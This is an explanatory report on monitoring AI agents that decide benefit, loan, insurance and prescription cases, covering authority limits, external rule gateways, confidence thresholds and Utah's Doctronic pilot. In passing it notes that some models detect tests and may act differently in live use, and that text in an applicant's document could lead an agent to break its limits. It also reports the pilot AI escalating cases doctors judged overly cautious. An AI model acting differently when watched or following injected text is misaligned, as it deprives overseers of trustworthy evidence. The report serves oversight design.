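# Monitoring autonomous AI agents that make high-stakes decisions

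## What is an autonomous decision agent, and what can be monitored once it is in use?

An autonomous decision agent is an AI system that decides individual cases and carries out its decisions. It reads an application for a benefit, a loan or a course of treatment, then approves it, denies it, or passes it to a person, which is called *escalation*. Organisations in health care, public benefits, credit and insurance now use these agents to make *consequential decisions*, meaning those that materially affect a person's health, money, rights or access to a service. The organisation that uses the agent is the *deployer*. It is often separate from the developer of the underlying model, and it holds the case files, complaints and appeals that monitoring depends on.

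*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in use. This review for NIST, the US standards institute, drew on 87 papers and three workshops. Experts agreed that deployed systems need monitoring, but proven methods and shared terms were only beginning to emerge.

### How a decision agent differs from other software

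Banks and benefit offices automated decisions long before AI agents existed, mostly with rule engines. A rule engine applies conditions written in advance, so the same application always gets the same answer and anyone with access can see why. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, gives an example of a good fixed rule in an interview for *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026): never approve customers whose business is in a particular country. Predictable software can still do great damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients based on a formula.

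An autonomous decision agent interprets material that fixed rules can't handle, such as accounts scattered over several documents or an invoice in a foreign language, and then acts on its interpretation. A risk score is only a number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default, and a person or a rule has to set a cut-off before it can determine a decision. An assistant drafts a recommendation, but a person decides.

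Real systems combine these parts. In the insurance process that Wehmeyer describes, an agent extracts the facts from a claim and matches them to the customer's cover. The insurer's fixed rules then apply, routine claims go straight through, and a person handles the unusual ones. For monitoring, it matters most whether a person makes the decision before the result reaches the applicant, but surveys often don't make this clear. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* describes an older poll of 193 insurers that did ask about this. It found that 96 used AI claims models to inform their adjusters, nine used them for approvals and none used them for denials. The NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, also surveyed health insurers in 2025. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68% of those selling individual major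 medical cover were using or exploring AI for prior authorisation, an insurer's approval of a treatment in advance. That figure doesn't distinguish tools that sort the paperwork from tools that approve the treatment.

Four systems show the range of what is in use:

- In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, though after seven months doctors still reviewed its work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.
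- Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, uses AI to help screen requests for certain treatments in its WISeR programme.
- The lending platform Upstart tells investors that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side.
- Brazil's social security institute, the INSS, put 2.2 million benefit requests through automatic analysis in 2023, 70% more than the year before, as the news site Anota Manaus reported.

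The Brazilian system may be closer to a rule engine than an agent, but it poses the same monitoring problem, and auditors have examined it in unusual detail.

Full autonomy is still rare. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 5% of financial organisations that use agents let them take critical actions alone. Another 33% let them act alone only in low-risk situations, and 55% keep them under active human oversight. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), only 52% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting agents, and more than half of those were only running pilots. Together, the surveys suggest that 2–3% of financial firms let an agent take critical actions alone, though this estimate is rough because the surveys covered different firms.

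### Why testing before release is not enough

Deployers can test an agent on old cases with known answers before using it on live ones. These tests cost little and harm nobody. An agent that fails should not be used on live cases, but a pass is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent will handle them well.

An agent's error rate can change once it is in use because the mix of cases changes. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of simple claims and 12% of complicated ones. On a test set with four simple claims for every complicated one, it errs on 4%. If a large employer then closes and the agent starts receiving equal numbers of each, its error rate rises to 7%, although it is as accurate as before on each type of claim.

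The agent can also change after testing, because vendors release new versions of their models and deployers edit the prompt, the written instructions that tell the model how to handle a case. Either change can alter thousands of decisions, and the old test results then no longer describe the system in use. Participants in the NIST workshops described the difficulty of keeping up with "rapid releases from vendors". Even an unchanged system can give different outputs for the same input, as Rao and colleagues point out, so running a test set once shows only one of the answers the agent might give to each case. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in live use.

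People also adapt to the agent. Applicants and their advisers learn which phrases get a claim approved, and staff who once read every file may start to skim. One workshop participant called this kind of change in users "interpretive drift" and asked how anyone could document it.

Deployers often learn late, or never, whether an agent's decision was correct. A loan, for example, can take years to go bad. Rao and colleagues cite research on live systems in which the correct answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", so a deployer may run an agent for months before it has any outcomes to compare with the test result.

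Tests are also too small to catch rare failures reliably. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an agent that works without step-by-step instructions, and that testing such behaviour thoroughly costs more than most deployers can afford. If a failure occurs in one case in 1,000, a test of 1,000 cases will miss it more than a third of the time. The same failure will occur about ten times a month in an office that handles 10,000 cases in that time.

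### Two kinds of error, and an invented agency

A denial or approval is *wrongful* if a correct application of the rules would have reversed it. Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals are discovered in different ways.

People who are wrongly denied know they were denied and have a reason to object, so complaints and appeals reveal some of these errors. Others go undetected because the applicant believes the denial letter or is too exhausted to contest it. Even when an error is corrected, the harm begins before the correction. Correio da Manhã (2025) reported that Aroldo Cedraz, who led an examination of INSS denials at Brazil's federal audit court, warned that undue denials can put a claimant's subsistence at risk.

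People rarely appeal a decision to give them money, so a benefit office may not learn of a wrongful approval until an auditor reopens the file. In lending and medicine, wrongful approvals surface when a borrower defaults or a patient falls ill on a drug that a doctor would have stopped. Lenders have the opposite blind spot from benefit offices, because they see which approved borrowers default but never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

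An invented benefits agency makes the problem concrete. Its agent handles 10,000 claims a month, or 500 per working day.

| Result | Claims per month | Per working day | In truth wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,000 | 350 | 210 | 3% |
| Denied | 2,000 | 100 | 300 | 15% |
| Escalated to a caseworker | 1,000 | 50 | – | – |
| The agent's own decisions (approved or denied) | 9,000 | 450 | 510 | 5.7% |

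The agency can get the monthly and daily counts from its records. It does not know the values in the last two columns, and the purpose of monitoring is to estimate them.

The agent's error rate depends on the denominator. Of the claims that the agent decides itself, 7,090 come from people who are entitled to the benefit. It correctly approves 6,790 of these and wrongly denies 300. Those 300 make up 15% of all its denials but only 4.2% of the claims from entitled people. The agent also approves 210 of the 1,910 claims from people who are not entitled, or 11%. An agency that wanted to look good could cite the agent's overall accuracy of 94.3%, while a critic could cite the 15% of denials that are wrong, and both figures would be correct.

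### Three kinds of signal

The agency can watch whether the agent stays within its powers, what mix of decisions it produces, and what becomes of those decisions afterwards.

An *authority limit* is a rule, enforced from outside the agent, on which decisions the agent may take without a person. The agency might let the agent approve payments up to a certain sum and send larger ones to a caseworker. Because separate software checks each decision as it happens, a breach or a blocked attempt shows up within seconds. A sudden run of blocked attempts suggests that the agent, its instructions or the incoming claims have changed. The check does not detect mistakes within the limit. All 300 wrongful denials could be small, routine claims that the agent had authority to refuse. Not all organisations stop an agent at its limit. TechIntelPro reported that, in a survey across industries, 38% of respondents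 require human approval when agents exceed their scope, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically.

The *decision distribution* describes an agent's results over a period. It includes the shares of approvals, denials and escalations, the amounts, and the stated reasons, in total and by group of applicants. The agency's agent approves 70% of claims, denies 20% and escalates 10%. The agency can compute these figures every evening without knowing which decisions were right. A jump from 100 denials a day to 200 would be obvious immediately, but a drift of a few claims a day would take weeks to distinguish from chance.

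A shift in the distribution of decisions is a reason to review individual cases. The first finding in an audit by CGU, Brazil's comptroller general, was a rise in the share of benefit requests denied, which the auditors linked to the introduction of automatic analysis. The rise alone doesn't show whether the extra denials were wrong, since the earlier human decisions may have been too generous. A steady distribution is even weaker evidence about whether decisions are correct, because wrong approvals and wrong denials can offset each other. The invented agency's agent approves 70% of claims and denies 20%. Without its 510 errors, which largely cancel out, it would approve 7,090 claims (71%) and deny 1,910 (19%). Managers can also focus on the wrong share. In Mills's interview, Wehmeyer warns that the proportion of cases handled without a person can rise while the system approves bad loans.

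*Outcome measures* give direct evidence of whether decisions were right, but most of them are slow. Complaints arrive within days or weeks. The *appeal rate*, the share of denials that applicants appeal, isn't final until the deadline for filing has passed. The *overturn rate*, the share of decided appeals that reverse the original decision, takes longer still because the appeals must first be decided. Neither rate detects wrongful approvals or wrongful denials that nobody appeals. Where people check the agent's decisions before they take effect, the deployer can also measure the *override rate*, the share of decisions that a human reviewer changes. This rate is available the same day, and the pattern of changes can show which types of case the agent keeps getting wrong. But a low override rate can mean either that the agent is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive.

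The deployer has to collect the remaining outcome measure itself. An *audit sample* is a random selection of decided cases that qualified people decide again to estimate the error rate. It covers both approvals and denials, whether or not the applicant complained. In the invented agency, 100 randomly chosen denials would contain 15 wrongful ones on average, and 100 approvals would contain three. Auditing human decisions in the same way lets the deployer compare the agent with the people it replaces. Audits require skilled labour, and the estimated error rate is only as reliable as the reviewers' decisions.

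Brazil's federal audit court found faults in 10.94% of the automatic denials issued by the INSS, the country's social security agency, from January to May 2024, and in 13.20% of the manual denials from 2023, according to Correio da Manhã. The automatic denials had the lower rate, but the two sets come from different periods and may not contain the same sorts of claim, and the court left out disability benefits, among others. The INSS responded that it had reviewed nearly 30,000 cases in a year and upheld the final decision in 91.8% of them, even where something in the file needed adjusting, Anota Manaus reported. Auditors therefore have to decide beforehand whether they are counting badly handled files or wrong results, since only a wrong result makes a denial wrongful.

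## What may the agent decide on its own, and how are those limits enforced?

Before an agent takes its first live case, the deployer has to decide what it may do without a person's approval. Most deployers combine several limits on its authority. The insurer Allianz, for instance, uses AI agents in Australia on claims for food that spoils during storms and other disasters. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, claims under AUD 500 now take less than a day instead of about seven, and any likely rejection goes to an experienced claims handler. So the agents work on one kind of small claim and can't reject any themselves. They might not be able to approve payments alone either, since an earlier Allianz article, *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, describes a claim that took under five minutes to get through "the final human review".

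### Types of authority limit

The simplest limit is a list of the cases the agent may decide, such as the 191 drugs in Utah's prescription pilot. A deployer can also list the cases the agent may not decide. A list of permitted cases is safer than a list of exclusions alone, because an unforeseen kind of case goes to a person instead of the agent. Wehmeyer told Mills that banks and insurers often start with a narrow group of straightforward cases and add more as the agent proves accurate.

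A *money ceiling* restricts the agent to cases up to a certain amount, which limits the loss from any one mistaken payment. How many cases go to a person depends on the size of the claims. At Allianz, 95% of food-spoilage claims are for AUD 500 or less, so a ceiling of AUD 500 would send only about one in twenty to a person. The deployer should apply the ceiling to the amount claimed as well as the amount paid. A denial pays nothing, so a ceiling on payments alone would let the agent refuse a $50,000 claim on its own.

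Under *one-sided authority*, the agent may approve a claim on its own, but only a person may deny one. Some US laws require this of health insurers by reserving denials for clinicians. A lender or a pharmacy may want the reverse, because a wrongful approval there can do more harm than a wrongful denial.

A *confidence threshold* lets the agent's answer stand only if the agent reports enough confidence in it. Allianz's German pet insurance uses roughly this method, with software that reads the vet's invoice, checks it against the policy and passes uncertain cases to staff. In 2025 the software settled 49.7% of claims with no human involvement.

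The deployer can also cap the number or total value of decisions per hour or day, and set stricter rules for irreversible ones. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, published a framework for AI agents in 2026 that calls for human approval at important checkpoints, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". A government statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, adds limits on the tools and data that an agent can reach. An agent with no connection to the payment system can't pay anyone, whatever it decides. Deployers can also make some decisions reversible. If the agency holds each payment for a day, staff have that day to stop it, but they have no such window when an agent refuses urgent treatment.

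### Rules that run outside the model

A separate program between the agent and the payment system can enforce these limits. The agent proposes a decision, and the program checks it against the rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. This avoids the risk of relying on the agent's prompt. The model would usually follow limits written there, but it might misread one, or text in an applicant's document might cause it to break one.

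Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a standard file for such rules that both people and software can read. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. One example governs an agent that makes payments for a bank's customers. Slightly simplified, its main rules are:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed the identity check, there is no sanctions match, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, the amount is at most 2,000 and the customer has paid this payee before |
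| Escalate | The risk score is 0.70 or more, or this is a first payment of 1,000 or more to the payee, or the device is not trusted, or the location looks wrong, or the payee's name partly matches a watch list |
| Deny | The customer has not passed the identity check, or there is a sanctions match, or the account shows signs of fraud or tampering |

Suppose a customer asks the agent to send 1,500 to a landlord. If the customer has paid this landlord before and nothing else looks odd, the payment goes through. If the landlord is new, the payment waits for a supervisor.

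The table also shows that written rules can easily leave gaps. A payment of 2,500 to a familiar payee is too large for the allow rule but meets none of the conditions for escalation or denial. No rule covers a payment of 500 to a new payee either. Programs might differ on whether to block these payments or let them through, so the rules need a default, and the safest is to escalate anything that no rule covers. The rules also need an order of priority, because a payment with a high risk score and a sanctions match meets the conditions for both escalation and denial. Mavračić supplies a program that checks a card's format, dates and permitted effects, but none of its listed checks tests whether every payment matches a rule.

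Mavračić places enforcement in gateways or other software around the agent, but also describes agents that read and enforce their own cards. An agent that enforces its own limits has no authority limit in the sense used here, since the same fault could corrupt both the decision and the check. Even with a separate gateway, a mistaken agent can still get a bad payment through if it fills in the risk score or the identity check result itself, so the bank's own systems should supply those values.

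The cards also control changes to the limits. Each card has a version number, and any change creates a new version that needs fresh approval. Exceptions expire. In a medical example, a remote clinic can override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve. These are worked examples of a design, and Mavračić reports no results from a live bank or hospital.

### Exposure across many decisions

A ceiling on each decision doesn't limit the total across all decisions. If the benefits agency's agent may approve claims of up to $500 and decides 500 claims a day, it can pay out $250,000 a day, or $5 million in a month of 20 working days, without breaching its limit.

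On an ordinary day it would pay far less, $105,000 for 350 approvals averaging $300 each. The agency could add a cap of $130,000 a day, after which every approval waits for a person. If a faulty update made the agent approve every claim at the full $500, the cap would stop it after 260 claims, about halfway through the day. An hourly cap would stop it sooner. Approvals normally total about $13,000 an hour, so the agency could set the hourly cap at $20,000, which the faulty agent would reach after 40 claims, in under 40 minutes.

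Even the $250,000 figure assumes that the agent pays each claim only once. If a fault made it pay the same claim repeatedly, that figure would not limit the losses. Something very similar happened in automated share trading in 2012.

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, received 212 orders from small investors and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

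The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a running count of the shares traded to stop once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count elsewhere in the code and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the first suitable orders to reach the eighth server started it again. Without a working count, it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

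A limit on the total could have caught the fault, but a limit on the size of each order would not have, because the average trade was for about 100 shares. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the trades, but had not connected it to the router. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight then removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

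The US market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset total. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders of unreasonable size or price, whether individually or over a short period. The broker must keep its financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control". For a decision agent, the equivalents would be a daily cap on total payments, a limit on each payment with an hourly cap, and a block on paying the same claim twice. The deployer, rather than the agent's vendor, would set these limits.

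The rule doesn't specify how high a limit should be. SEC staff left that to "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal note published by Mondaq. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, reports that examiners have found unreasonable thresholds and firms that exempted whole types of order from their checks. FINRA also expects firms to document why they change a threshold and to restore the old one after a temporary increase. A benefits agency would likewise have good reason to raise the daily cap while claims poured in after a flood, but it would be exposed for months if nobody lowered the cap again.

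### Choosing which cases go to a person

Lists, ceilings and caps don't depend on how well the agent has understood a case. A confidence threshold tries to use that information. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out a way to choose the threshold. The agent completes every case and states its confidence. If this is at or above the threshold, the answer stands, and otherwise a person decides. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the agent settles, and the *human-review rate* is the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

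overall reliability = coverage × agent accuracy + (1 − coverage) × human accuracy

Here, agent accuracy is measured only on the cases the agent settles, and human accuracy only on the cases escalated to a person. The benefits agency's agent settles 90% of claims and gets 94.3% of those right. If caseworkers get 90% of the escalated claims right, overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.943 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.939.

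That is slightly below the agent's own 94.3%, but the agency may still be right to escalate, because the escalated claims are probably the hard ones. If the agent would get only 70% of them right, letting it decide everything would lower reliability to 0.9 × 0.943 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.919. Escalation helps whenever people are more accurate than the agent on the cases they receive.

Suppose the agency raises the threshold so that caseworkers review 20% of claims instead of 10%. The benefit depends on whether low confidence predicts the agent's errors. In the second row below, the extra 1,000 claims contain 200 of the agent's 510 errors. In the third row, confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so the extra claims contain only a proportional share of the errors.

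| Threshold | Coverage | Agent accuracy | Overall reliability | Errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 610 |
| Higher, with informative confidence | 80% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 510 |
| Higher, with uninformative confidence | 80% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 653 |

With uninformative confidence, the agency doubles its caseworkers' load and makes more mistakes than before.

Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. Each audit asked a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system could answer yes, answer no, or report that the data was missing or the case medically ambiguous. The researchers chose a threshold for each system using half the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. To qualify, a system had to reach 76% overall reliability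 at the lower end of the margin of error. Fifteen qualified, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so only by sending every case to a person.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy could need very different amounts of human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. People had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2, the system that failed, was among the three most accurate. Its threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target to rule out that its true reliability was lower than required.

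These results depend on the researchers' assumption that people would get 90% of the escalated cases right. No clinician reviewed those cases. When the researchers assumed 80% instead, the average review rate over a range of accuracy targets rose from 53% to 76%. An accuracy target of 76% is also low for decisions about someone's health or income. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people.

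An agent is well *calibrated* if it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The method can work with a poorly calibrated agent, as long as answers with lower confidence are wrong more often, because the deployer can find the right cut-off from cases with known answers. But it is risky to take the stated confidence at face value. When systems in the clinical test answered that data was missing, they stated 84% confidence on average, but only 54% of those answers were correct. One of Mavračić's example cards lets a medical triage agent make routine recommendations at a confidence of 0.8 or more. If the agent were as overconfident as those systems, this rule would let through many wrong answers.

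If confidence scores rank cases in the wrong order, no threshold can fix that. A threshold also can't separate cases that share the same score, and the Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. A model update can change the scores as well, so Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any material change to the agent.

The type of answer can be as useful as the confidence. The researchers also tried sending every "missing data" or "ambiguous" answer to a person and applying the threshold only to the rest. On average, this cruder rule needed slightly less review (48.9% of cases against 53.0%) because those answers were wrong more often, although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The benefits agency is in a similar position, since 15% of its agent's denials are wrong, compared with only 3% of its approvals.

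### When only denials need a person

Suppose the agency therefore takes away the agent's power to deny. Caseworkers now decide the 2,000 claims a month that the agent would have denied, and they again get 90% right. They approve 270 of the 300 people whom the agent would have wrongly denied. They also wrongly approve 170 of the 1,700 whom it would have correctly denied. Leaving aside the 1,000 claims that go to caseworkers either way, the errors change as follows:

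| Errors per month | Agent denies alone | Caseworkers decide denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 300 | 30 |
| Wrongful approvals | 210 | 380 |
| Total | 510 | 410 |

One objection to one-sided authority is that it shifts errors towards wrongful approvals, which rise by 81% here even though total errors fall. Incentives could raise them further. Only approvals go through without a caseworker, so an understaffed deployer has a reason to tune the agent towards approving. Applicants may also try more than once. The agent approves 11% of claims from people who are not entitled, so if one of them could withdraw and refile a claim twice, with an independent result each time, the chance of at least one approval would be about 30%.

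Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals do different amounts of harm, and other limits can contain the cost of wrongful approvals. With a $500 ceiling, the 170 extra wrongful approvals cost at most $85,000 a month. In return, 270 more people receive money they are entitled to. The exchange is worthwhile if a wrongful denial does more than about $315 of harm, before counting the caseworkers' time on 2,000 extra files. A wrongful denial probably does more harm than that to someone who needs the payment for food or rent.

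This reply depends on caseworkers judging the claims themselves instead of endorsing whatever the agent recommends, and on the agency auditing its approvals. The argument fails where a wrongful approval can injure someone, as in prescribing. In those cases, it makes more sense to reserve approvals for people.

### Signals from the limits

Each limit check leaves a record that the deployer can monitor. Mavračić's cards require a log of which rule applied, under what conditions and with what result, so the deployer can count blocked attempts for each rule. These counts help only if someone reads them. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's failure, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about rejected orders. The e-mails referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

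A count of zero can mean that the agent is staying within its limits or that the check has stopped working. The deployer can find out which by sending the gateway made-up cases that it should block, as Mavračić suggests. The payments card also sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that end in a rule breach, or 100 in 10,000. A working gateway should let none through, so even one breach points to a faulty rule or a way around the gateway.

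The escalation rate is another signal. If the benefits agency's rate rises from 50 claims a day to 80, the claims may have become harder, or a model update may have lowered the agent's stated confidence. A fall could mean that the agent has improved or that it has become overconfident. The target in the triage card is for clinicians to judge 90% of escalations warranted. An agent could meet that target by escalating only the most obvious cases, so the deployer also needs to audit a sample of the cases the agent didn't escalate.

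People adjust to money ceilings, and the change can be seen in the amounts they claim. Suppose the agency used to receive about 20 claims a day for $451–$500 and 18 for $501–$550. A few months after it introduces a $500 ceiling, it receives 32 and 6. The total hasn't changed, so about 12 claims a day have probably moved to $500 or less. Applicants or their advisers may have learned that smaller claims go through faster. If the ceiling applies only to payments, the agent could produce a similar pattern in its awards, for example by granting $495 on a claim for $540. The agency can distinguish the two causes by comparing the amounts claimed with the amounts awarded. It also needs figures from before the ceiling, because people favour round numbers and claims may already have bunched at $500.

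Applicants can also get around a $500 ceiling by splitting a $1,200 claim into three claims for $400 each. To catch this, the gateway has to add up claims from the same person, bank account or event over a period such as 30 days and compare the total with the ceiling. Mavračić's payments card has a simpler check, which flags more than three payments in an hour. A customer could therefore send three payments of 2,000 to familiar payees without raising the flag. A fourth payment within the hour would raise it but still go through, because the card's main rules don't refer to the flag.

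## How was an agent's authority widened step by step in Utah?

Utah planned to let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions in stages, with doctors checking less at each one. The service opened to patients in January 2026. A patient whose prescription has run out goes to Doctronic's website, answers a chatbot's questions and can get a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The fee is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary of the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore. A wrongful renewal can injure a patient, so the state needed good evidence each time before it let doctors check less.

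### The legal waiver

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties had signed it in October 2025.

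The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being listed as the prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. The waiver covers no other service, and anyone harmed by a renewal can still sue. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection.

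A state can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical care, but it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

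### What the AI may renew

The list of permitted drugs attached to the agreement has 192 entries (Fierce Healthcare counts 191), including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Doctors and pharmacists who advised the state had several riskier drugs removed before launch. The AI can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

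Each request goes through a series of checks:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the pill bottle.
2. The AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. It looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, in case a doctor has since changed the dose.
4. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
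5. It either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

The system automatically escalates a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complex or suggests that the drug is causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

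The AI therefore can't refuse a renewal on medical grounds by itself. But if it can't verify the patient's identity or read the label, it offers only an e-mail address for technical support. The patient is then in effect denied a renewal without a doctor having seen the request.

### Three phases

Published accounts disagree about how the checking declines. In Dinsmore's version, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random 10% or so. Fierce Healthcare puts the 10% sample in the second phase. The signed agreement counts patients, not renewals or drug classes, and keeps full review going for longer:

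| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the agreement, doctors check the first 250 renewals before issue across all nine drug classes combined, rather than 250 in each class, or 2,250 in total. They may therefore see very few renewals for the riskier drugs. If 4% of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner, doctors will check renewals for only ten such patients before the AI starts renewing blood thinners alone.

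In phase one, a doctor makes the final decision, so the AI is an assistant rather than a decision agent. In phase two, the AI makes the decision and the review comes afterward. The review can still catch a mistake, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

The agreement names the measures that Doctronic must report in each phase, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, Utah Department of Commerce officials wrote that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. Without a pass mark, the state has to decide what counts as consistent after it has seen the results, while the company is waiting to expand.

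Doctronic also sends the state a monthly report. It contains the numbers of approved and denied requests, how many of each a doctor reviewed, the agreement rate for each group, complaints, and extracts from a random selection of cases. Doctronic must report any patient harm it becomes aware of. This requirement is weak because a patient who bleeds on a renewed blood thinner and goes to hospital may never tell Doctronic. The agreement schedules a review of clinical outcomes, but only once a year and only in phase three.

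### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in phase one, which the agreement limits to 250 patients, so the table shows what the published percentages would mean for 250 requests.

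| Result | Published share | In 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 72% of requests | 180 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 164 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted the renewal | 6% of recommendations | 11 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 3% of recommendations | 5 |
| **AI escalated the case** | 28% of requests | 70 |
| Doctor found the escalation right | 69% of escalations | 48 |
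| Doctor found it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 22 |

With 180 recommendations, the 91% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The 97% counts renewals that either a first or a second doctor accepted. A second doctor read a file only when the first had asked for more information, so the second reading could raise the score but never lower it. If second doctors had also read the other 164 files and wanted more information in 9% of them, or 15, both doctors would have accepted only 149 of the 180 renewals, or 83%.

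The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor might not have known about it either. So the figures measure the doctors' agreement with the AI rather than its accuracy. The state has started an independent review, but Fierce Healthcare reported no findings from it.

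These results are lower than the figure officials had given earlier, when they said that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably comes from a study that Doctronic cited in its application, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

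The Office of AI Policy accepted the unnecessary escalations, writing in the data sheet quoted by TechTarget that "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome." Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If the system approved all 22 of the overly cautious cases in the table, its approval rate would rise from 72% to 81%. But the phase one results come from the more cautious version. A retuned AI would approve cases that the earlier version escalated, and it might also approve some of the 48 that were rightly escalated. The state would therefore have good reason to restart the count of 250.

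### What a clean record can justify

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its AI and its doctors disagreed, and none ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring, but a few hundred cases can't reveal much about rare errors.

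Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1.2%, the chance of 250 clean cases is about 5%, and it is smaller at any higher error rate. So after 250 clean cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean cases is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

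| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this would allow in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

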